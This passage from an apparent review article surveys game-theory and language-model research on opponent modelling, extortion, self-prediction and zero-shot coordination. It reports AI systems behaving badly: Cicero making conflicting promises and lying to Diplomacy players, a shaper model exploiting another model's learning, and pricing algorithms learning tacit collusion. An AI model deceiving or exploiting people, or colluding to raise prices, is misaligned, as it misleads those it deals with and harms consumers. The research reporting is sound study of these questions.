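- Δ*b* = α × ∂/∂*b* [*V*ᴮ(*a* + Δ*a*, *b*)]

Here Δ*a* and Δ*b* both depend on the current values of *a* and *b*, and α is the step size. Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy the two equations without going through the levels. These learners reached good outcomes over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA did. In the prisoner's dilemma, their total payoff was close to the maximum, though they didn't learn tit-for-tat.

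Earlier researchers had suspected that the false assumption also explained why LOLA learners can move away from a stable solution they have reached. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent learners can do this too, so correct beliefs about how the other agent learns are not enough to prevent it.

### Extortion

A player who can influence a learner can also exploit it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that guarantee one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does. In one, Ann looks only at the last round and cooperates with the probabilities below. A player's "surplus" is their payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

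| Last round | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Probability that Ann cooperates next | Change from her last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 | 4 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals Ann's surplus minus three times Bob's, divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average to zero, because Ann's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Her average surplus is therefore three times Bob's, whatever he does.

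If Bob always defects, both get 1. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91 and Ann gets 3.73, more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. So if Bob simply adjusts his policy to raise his own payoff, he will learn to cooperate, and Ann will gain more than he does.

Press and Dyson argue that only a player with a theory of mind can do better. If Bob realises that Ann can change her strategy, he may refuse to cooperate until she offers a fairer split. But this only works if Ann is watching how he plays. If she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing costs Bob money and achieves nothing.

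When two players use this strategy against each other, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortion does badly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies that forgive defection replace it.

Extortion can still work on people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones if the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a program they didn't expect to change.

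### From extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that learning to extort each other can lead two agents to cooperate. They trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other player lost 1.

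Each agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent didn't know which kind of player it was facing, so it had to work this out from the moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, standard reinforcement learning and a method based on Meulemans and colleagues' theory of embedded agents. The second method trains a network to predict observations, rewards and the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds. It then multiplies the predicted probability of each action by exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and β is a constant, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The network is later retrained on the games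 the agent has played, so its predictions of the agent's actions gradually include these improvements.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then changed the training in two ways, and either change was enough to make the agents defect:

- They told the agent at the start of each game whether it was facing a learner or, if not, gave it the fixed strategy's five probabilities.
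- They removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learners.

To explain these results, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. Its weights stayed the same during the game, so it was adapting "in context", using only the record of moves.
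2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking advantage of the way the frozen agent adapted.
3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and changes to their weights then reinforced this.

Two copies of Press and Dyson's fixed strategy would have kept defecting against each other, but these agents could still adapt to each other. Their ability to adapt also suggests why the two changes to the training prevented cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent, or never meets a variety of opponents, has little reason to learn to adapt during a game, so the other player has nothing to influence.

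The two changes are good evidence that these agents cooperated because they had to infer who they were playing, but they don't show that the agents represented each other's beliefs or goals. The result also comes from a single game and from networks with only 128 units in their memory layer. It wasn't fully stable either, since in the third step some pairs trained by standard reinforcement learning started to cooperate but later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way, because these models also adapt in context and learn from varied data.

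### Language models that influence a learner

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could influence how another learns. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model with about two billion parameters. One was an ordinary learner, whose weights changed after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", kept its weights fixed for 100 rounds, which spanned five of the learner's updates. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes and was rewarded in training for its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

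Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and got 1.00 each. A shaper got 3.96 per round, while the learner it played got 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, then reduced it almost to zero.

This goes beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, in which the victim always does better by cooperating, because here the learner could have earned more by defecting. It probably failed to learn this because by the end it hardly ever tried defecting. The shaper was therefore exploiting a weakness in how the other model learned, and a learner that explored more might have avoided this.

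The same method can help both players. In a stag hunt, hunting a stag gives the highest payoff, but only if both players do it, while hunting a hare gives a lower payoff but is safe. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair settled on stags, and both players got about 3.96. These games had only two actions, and the models couldn't talk to each other, so the experiments didn't test persuasion or promises.

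### Cicero

Persuasion and promises are central to the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the game and negotiates in ordinary language. A planning component predicted every player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's moves in response. It passed Cicero's planned moves, along with the moves it aimed to get from the other player, to a language model, which wrote messages to fit them. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

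Later research suggests that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was weak at deception and persuasion. Its messages may still have helped. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase.

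Researchers also disputed Cicero's honesty. Meta had tried to make it honest, but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) accuses it of planning deception, breaking agreements and lying. Playing as France, for example, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to support England if anyone moved there. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

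Cicero could break a promise without having planned to. Its messages were meant to match its current plan, but it made a new plan every turn and wasn't bound by the old one. A later attack on an ally is therefore weak evidence that it planned to deceive. The conflicting promises to Germany and England are stronger evidence, because Cicero made both during the same negotiations. This evidence is consistent with Wongkamjan and colleagues' finding, since a player can deceive often without being good at it.

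### High prices without a model of the rival

Agents can also learn to coordinate, and to punish those who don't, without any explicit model of each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *p*) for charging price *p* after recent prices *s*. When it earns profit π and the recent prices become *s*′, it updates the entry to

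(1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)],

where α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on future profits, and the maximum is over possible next prices *p*′. It usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random. The rival's past prices are part of *s*, but the algorithm makes no forecast of what the rival will do.

The algorithms learned to charge well above the competitive price and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. They did this without communicating or being told to collude. Prices were lower with three or four firms, but still high.

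Calvano and colleagues checked how their algorithms responded to a price cut, because high prices alone would not have shown collusion. In an earlier study by other researchers, algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, had also kept prices high, apparently because they had failed to learn the best strategy.

To see how a table can support punishment, suppose high prices earn each firm 3 per round. Undercutting earns 5 for one round, then 1 in each of two rounds of price war before prices recover. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 3 + 2.85 + 2.71 = 8.56 over the three rounds, while undercutting is worth 5 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 6.85. After enough trials, undercutting has a lower value in the table because of what usually follows it, even though the table doesn't represent what the rival believes or wants.

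These algorithms are independent learners, like the ones that defected in Foerster and colleagues' simulations. The two studies differ in their games, learning rules and exploration, and no general theory predicts what behavior independent learners will settle on. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, so it is unclear how quickly real firms' software could do the same.

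When agents keep to a shared pattern and punish those who break it, we can't conclude that they are modelling each other. A better test is to change what one of them knows. Suppose a firm learns that its rival's price feed will be down for a day. A firm that models what its rival can see could cut its price immediately, knowing the rival won't notice, whereas a Q-learner whose table covers only past prices would keep charging the high price.

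## Experiments on language models: reasoning about an opponent and about themselves

When researchers ask a language model to predict its rival's move, the model's own next move often doesn't fit the prediction. Researchers can't make this comparison with a pricing algorithm, because its table contains no predictions.

### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

Researchers have adapted most theory-of-mind tests for language models from tests for people, such as the story of Sally and her marble. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that these tests are "broken" for language models. If a person correctly predicts where Sally will look, we assume that the person would also use this prediction when choosing what to do. A language model may not. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish two abilities:

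- Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do. Beliefs, goals and emotions can stand in for actions here.
- Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. They measure it by regret, which is the payoff from the best possible play against that agent minus the payoff actually earned.

Most standard benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind.

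In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same choice every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is how far the model's average score falls below that of the best choice. If the opponent always plays rock, playing paper scores 1 per round, while choosing at random scores 0 on average, for a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05 per round, but its actual regret was 0.97. Like most of the models, it chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which is the Nash equilibrium strategy but does poorly against this opponent. The best of the eight models, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.54.

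A simple learning program that kept track of past moves and payoffs did better than all of them, with a regret of 0.08. It doesn't represent anyone's beliefs or goals, so doing well in this experiment doesn't require theory of mind in the usual sense. The experiment does show that a model can make a correct forecast and then fail to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

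### GPT-4 in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in GPT-4. One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns.

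GPT-4 played ten rounds as the football fan, against a program that alternated between the two options. It chose football every time, so the players matched in only five rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. If it had alternated too, it would have earned 85. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it was only watching the game.

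GPT-4 began alternating in the fifth round when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The researchers then had 195 people play against either the plain GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. People who played the version that predicted first coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes, reached mutual cooperation slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and were more likely to think they were playing a human.

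In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since defecting throughout is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating.

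*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises several studies of the much stronger models that have since replaced GPT-4 and the others in this study. In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, 25 models played 38 games, and the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Unlike GPT-4, the models also switched to defection in the last round of games with a known end. In other studies, models trained to reason at length contributed less to a common fund than models without this training. Newer models therefore seem better at using what they know about a game's end, but this often makes them less cooperative.

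### Games that reveal the depth of reasoning

A model that plays a famous game well may be recalling the answer. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which researchers changed a game's payoffs and models went on playing the textbook strategy, although it was no longer the best. The games they designed to separate levels of reasoning are "level-K distinguishable". If *a*(*k*) is the action of a level-*k* player, this means that

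*a*(*j*) ≠ *a*(*k*) for any two different levels *j* and *k* from 0 to *K*.

They invented a game, Ring 11–20, that meets this condition up to level 9. Five players sit in a circle, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra points for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. Players at each higher level expect both neighbours to be one level below them.

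| Level | Expects both neighbours to choose | Best response | Points expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

The pattern of subtracting 3 breaks at level 4, where choosing 8 would earn 18 points with the larger bonus, but choosing 18 earns 21 with the smaller one. A model that just continued the sequence 20, 17, 14, 11 would get level 4 wrong. At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, so choosing 20 no longer identifies a single level.

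Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three familiar games. The first is a version of the 11–20 game with numbers from 50 to 70. The second is an auction in which both players pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. In the third, two players each demand a share of 20 units. Four models from 2026 played all four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. The opponent usually played the action for its level but sometimes deviated, with three noise settings. The table gives the percentage of correct replies at the lowest noise setting, first with the level described and then with past moves only.

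| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, modified | 49 / 81 | 91 / 91 | 89 / 90 | 90 / 81 |
| Auction | 54 / 14 | 93 / 10 | 88 / 14 | 91 / 18 |
| Demands | 49 / 2 | 84 / 1 | 88 / 3 | 87 / 1 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41 / 61 | 86 / 64 | 71 / 66 | 87 / 55 |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models were usually right, even at depths far beyond the one or two steps that people typically take. But the models were following a stated procedure, whereas people in experiments have to judge how deeply others think. Sonnet's replies were nearly always within one level of the correct one. Above level 4, it tended to stop one step short, although the individual steps in its written reasoning were right. The prompts also changed at this point, from descriptions such as "a deeply strategic thinker" to numbered levels, so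 the wording may have caused the errors.

### Why accuracy fell when models saw only past moves

The scoring may explain much of the drop in accuracy. Zhang and Sarkar counted a reply as correct if it was the best response to the action an opponent at that level usually plays. But the models saw a mixture of actions, and the best response to the mixture can differ.

In the auction, the prize is worth 12 and a tie pays each player 6. A level-4 opponent usually bids 4, so the "correct" reply is 5. But under the rule that generated the past moves, this opponent bids 4 only 63% of the time and bids more the rest of the time. Against this opponent, a bid of 5 earns 4.0 on average and a bid of 6 earns 4.9. A model that responded well to what it saw would therefore be marked one level off, and between 78% and 90% of the replies in the auction were within one level. The gap is wider in the demands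 game, where the "correct" demand of 13 against a level-6 opponent earns 5.4 on average, while a demand of 10 earns 8.1 but doesn't correspond to any level.

In the modified 11–20 game, the past moves clustered much more tightly around one number, and accuracy stayed high. But a model could do well by subtracting 2 from the opponent's most common number, without reasoning about what the opponent believed. So neither the high nor the low scores are a good measure of theory of mind.

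Zhang and Sarkar also looked for "explicit mentalizing", where a model writes in its reasoning that the opponent is thinking about the model's choice. When models had only past moves to go on, all four were more accurate in trials with such statements. Sonnet was correct in 40% of these trials and 19% of the others, and DeepSeek in 21% and 10%. Models may have written such statements more often in easier games, so this doesn't show that mentalizing made them more accurate. Sonnet mentalized least, in 6% of trials compared with DeepSeek's 66%, but by these figures Sonnet's overall accuracy was the highest of the four, at about 21%.

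A stronger test is to make a model reason about its opponent and see whether it plays better, as Akata and colleagues did. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. After each of the opponent's moves, a language model suggests beliefs or intermediate reasoning that could have led from the situation to that move. The system keeps the most frequent explanations and uses them to predict the next move. In several multiplayer games, it outperformed other ways of prompting language models to reason.

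Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, found no significant effect from adding a separate step for beliefs about the opponent. But they measured how closely the models' depth of reasoning matched people's, rather than how well the models played. In their game, a two-player version of guessing two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice, but only 12% of students and 38% of experts had chosen it.

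### Does a model change its level during a game?

Teo argues that language models are "static" level-k players, which pick a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and then stay at it. He tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In his public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Each token contributed to a common fund returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

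People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used, their contributions then fell by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' average contributions instead rose slightly over the ten rounds, at every model size. When the prompt gave the other players' average contribution, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed roughly half a token more for each extra token the others gave, which is similar to what many people do. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it did not contribute less in the final round, even when the prompt stated that it was the last.

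The rising contributions are weak evidence that models don't update. People who start out willing to contribute often give less once they see others giving little, but a group of four identical models may contain no free-riders to react to. The unchanged contribution in the last round is better evidence, but it applies only to these small, older models. Teo acknowledges that the stronger models in Affonso's benchmark behave differently.

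The models also varied much less than people. In the guessing game, the largest one chose 44.4 almost every time, while human guesses spread across several levels. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, spread each model's guesses around a single number but didn't produce a mixture of levels. Combining models with different settings brought the spread closer to the human one. An agent that learned about people by playing against copies of one model would therefore underestimate how much people differ.

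### Influence may matter more than prediction

Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, studied which abilities are associated with success when models can talk to each other. Eight models, including GPT-5, played 928 games with two to five players. The games included coalition formation, sharing a limited resource, and a multiplayer Battle of the Sexes. In each round, the models exchanged private messages, predicted what each other player would do, and then acted.

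GPT-5 had the highest overall rating, though Qwen3-235B did better in the Battle of the Sexes. The researchers compared pairs of players on seven measures to see which predicted the higher score. The best predictors were influence over others' decisions and transparency (how accurately others predicted a player's moves). Learning from earlier rounds came next, followed by assertiveness. Planning ahead and accuracy in predicting others were the least useful predictors.

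It makes sense that transparency is valuable in games where players need to coordinate, because a driver who is easy to predict at the tunnel is easier to avoid. The low value of prediction is harder to interpret. All the models had to make predictions before acting, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without predicting. Some may also have predicted well and then ignored their predictions, like the models playing rock-paper-scissors. A language model, GPT-5 mini, rated influence by reading the players' messages and private reasoning. When a second model rated influence and the other measures GPT-5 mini had judged, the two models' ratings matched exactly in only 54% of cases.

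When the researchers removed communication, the differences between the models became much smaller. The results may therefore be better evidence about negotiation than about games in which players can't talk.

### Telling a model that its opponents are like itself

A model that can predict its own behaviour should be able to use that ability when it plays against a copy of itself. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, looked for signs of this in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. He gave 28 models three versions of the prompt, which described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you", and each model played each version 50 times.

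Kim classified 21 of the models as self-aware, mainly because they guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and AI models like themselves. But guessing lower against AI only requires expecting AI models to play closer to the equilibrium than people do. This expectation is reasonable, since people in Nagel's experiment averaged 36.7, while models in another study that Teo cites guessed about 18.

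The relevant comparison for self-awareness is between guesses against "other AI models" and guesses against "AI models like you". The median difference was 0 and the average was 1.15 points. For 20 of the 21 models, the average guess was lower against models like themselves. Twelve models already had a median of 0 against other AI models, so their medians couldn't go lower, as Kim acknowledges. The small difference might reflect a self-model, but "like you" may also have suggested that the opponents were especially capable.

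GPT-3.5, one of the seven remaining models, had a median guess of 50 in all three versions. If it had predicted that its copies would guess 50, its best response would have been about 33. A better test of self-modelling would check whether a model's guess is a good response to what its copies actually guess.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a similar comparison in a public goods game with 20 rounds. In the two-player version, each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to contribute. The total contribution is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If *C* is a player's contribution and *T* is the total, the player gets

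(10 − *C*) + 0.8*T*.

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so in a single round it does best to contribute nothing, whatever the other player does. But if the other player is certain to contribute the same amount, *C*, its payoff is 10 + 0.6*C*, and contributing all 10 points is best. A model that reasoned like an embedded agent should therefore contribute more if it thinks it is playing a copy of itself.

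In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. They also included an instruction to put the common good first, an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, or neither. The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when a model was told it was playing itself, for pairs in which both players had the same instruction.

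| Model | Common good, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Own payoff, study 1 | Own payoff, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In study 1, models given the selfish instruction contributed more when they thought they were playing themselves, as we would expect if they were reasoning about a copy. But models told to put the common good first contributed less in that case, which such reasoning doesn't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of being exploited. The prompts also repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repetition as a hint. In one game it mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder" and the "competitive framing".

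In study 2, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, named the opponent only at the start, and asked for a number without reasoning. Most of the effects shrank, and several changed direction. In study 3, each model played three real copies of itself. With the common-good instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when the prompt identified its opponents, the opposite of the result in study 1. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

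A model's name can therefore affect how it plays, but the direction of the effect depends on the wording and the setting. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves in their written reasoning, so the cause of the changes is unclear. Researchers have also had copies of a model play coordination games, where both players want the same outcome and fear of exploitation matters less.

### Can models predict themselves better than outsiders can?

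A more direct test of self-prediction compares a model's forecasts of its own behaviour with another model's forecasts of that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes an influential experiment of this kind by Binder and colleagues. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of a response would be. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models predicted it.

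Differences in the two models' training data and habits may be enough to explain this advantage without introspection, by making each model worse at predicting the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which models were better at predicting other models that resembled them, and had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce.

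*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much explanations of a model's behaviour improve a predictor's forecasts of it. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some models could draw on their private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage. This is good evidence that models have useful information about their own behaviour, though similarity could also explain part of the result.

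Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported these weights accurately. This result is harder to explain by similarity, because an outsider couldn't have guessed the weights from general knowledge. However, the models may have recalled facts about themselves that they learned during training, without observing how they were making a choice.

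### Is this self-awareness?

"Self-prediction" is a fair description of these results. Whether "self-awareness" is also fair depends on its definition. Kim uses the term for any difference in strategy that depends on the type of opponent, and says he doesn't mean consciousness. By that definition, a chess program that played differently against humans and computers could count as self-aware, even if it had no representation of itself.

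Singh and colleagues set two conditions for the stronger claim that a model can inspect its own internal states. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on something that isn't available from the input. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this with models' reports of their temperature setting. A model with access to its own setting should report it more accurately than a different model that sees the same prompt and the sentence the first model wrote. Singh and colleagues note that apparent successes can fail such a comparison.

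Their second condition is that the model must represent its own state as a state. An accurate report is not enough, because a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large might always be right without needing any representation of itself.

They applied these conditions to earlier experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well. In another, by Lindsey, Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept directly to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the same model, but they gave four open models an extra condition in which only the prompt's text pushed them towards the concept. The models often reported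 that someone had altered their activity in this condition too. They seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell where it came from.

These experiments don't prove that models lack self-awareness, and people also often give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Nor do they test whether a model uses information about itself when it makes a decision. A model might perfectly predict its own contribution to a public goods game but not use that prediction when playing against a copy of itself. GPT-4 similarly predicted that its partner would alternate but kept choosing football.

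## Experiments on language models: coordinating without communication

In a public goods game, a model may contribute less to avoid being exploited, but at the tunnel Ann and Bob only have to make choices that fit together. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting independently developed agents to succeed together the first time they meet, without practice or prior communication. The agents' designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular game.

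### How self-play breeds private codes

Cooperative agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent learns alongside the same partner it will have when tested. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why this fails with strangers. Ann sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter from A to D, and Bob guesses the number. They score 1 if he is right and lose 1 if he is wrong. Suppose that early in training Ann happens to send C for 1 and Bob guesses 1. The reward reinforces both choices, and eventually every number has its own letter. All 24 possible codes work equally well, and chance determines which one a pair learns.

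Each pair then scores 1 per round. Cross-play tests an agent with a partner from a different pair. If the two codes are unrelated, Bob reads one letter in four correctly on average, so the expected score is ¼ − ¾ = −0.5. He would do better to refuse to guess, which scores 0.

### Other-play and off-belief learning

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed two remedies for reinforcement-learning agents. Other-play, from 2020, trains agents to ignore distinctions that are arbitrary because of a symmetry in the game. Suppose two players each pull one of five levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 point on four of the levers and 0.9 on the fifth. Self-play agents settle on one of the four, so two agents trained separately match a quarter of the time and average 0.25. Under other-play, the training program keeps shuffling the four identical levers in one player's view, so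 the pair can't learn to favour one of them. Only the fifth lever stays recognisable, so both players learn to pull it and score 0.9.

Off-belief learning, from 2021, stops an agent from reading hidden meaning into its partner's moves. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. If Ann tells Bob that one of his cards is red, he may take this as a signal to play it. An off-belief learner interprets the hint as though Ann had chosen her move at random, so it learns only that the card is red. This keeps it from being misled by conventions it doesn't share with its partner, but it also loses the benefit of shared ones.

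### Cat and Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models avoid private codes without special training. Their main example is Cat and Dog, a game from the research on off-belief learning. A wall separates Ann from Bob, and either a cat or a dog is on Ann's side. She can end the game, remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or signal to him by turning on a light on his side or leaving it off. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. Both players receive the same score.

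| Ann's move | Bob's move | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall (costs 5) | Names the animal he sees (earns 10) | 5 |
| Uses the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *q*, a signal is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10, which beats the safe score of 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. If he declines to guess a tenth of the time, *q* has to be above 0.775. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so for strangers *q* is about one half, a signal is worth about nothing, and Ann should remove the wall.

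Other-play and off-belief learning both lead to this choice, but for different reasons. Suppose turning on the light slightly lowered the score and dogs were slightly rarer than cats. The game would then have no symmetry, and other-play could settle on the code that uses the light less often, in which "on" means dog. An off-belief learner would still remove the wall, because Bob could learn nothing about the animal from a light that Ann switched at random.

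The language models often did worse than the safe score, although they were prompted to play well with independently developed partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Ann, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural" convention was "on means dog" and guessed wrong.

Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Possibly, a model playing Ann reasons only about the animal in front of it and treats "on" as the natural signal for that animal. Reasoning about what it would do with the other animal would have revealed the problem. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall as Ann and declined to guess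 as Bob when they saw only the light.

Wording changed the models' behaviour even when the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was a red or blue light, and Qwen3-14B ended the game more often when the description was in German.

### An identical partner and more reasoning

A model that always found the same code natural could coordinate with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues therefore told models that they were playing an identical instance of themselves, which gave any model with a consistent code a good reason to use the light. Gemini 3 Pro successfully coordinated with its copy in this way.

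Most didn't, and they coordinated less well than before. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often. The models acted as if they could count on their copies to use the same code, even though they had no stable code.

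More reasoning had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0% of trials at low reasoning effort, 13% at medium and 74% at high. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, but GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high. When the smaller models reasoned for longer, they more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist.

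### When labels help and when they mislead

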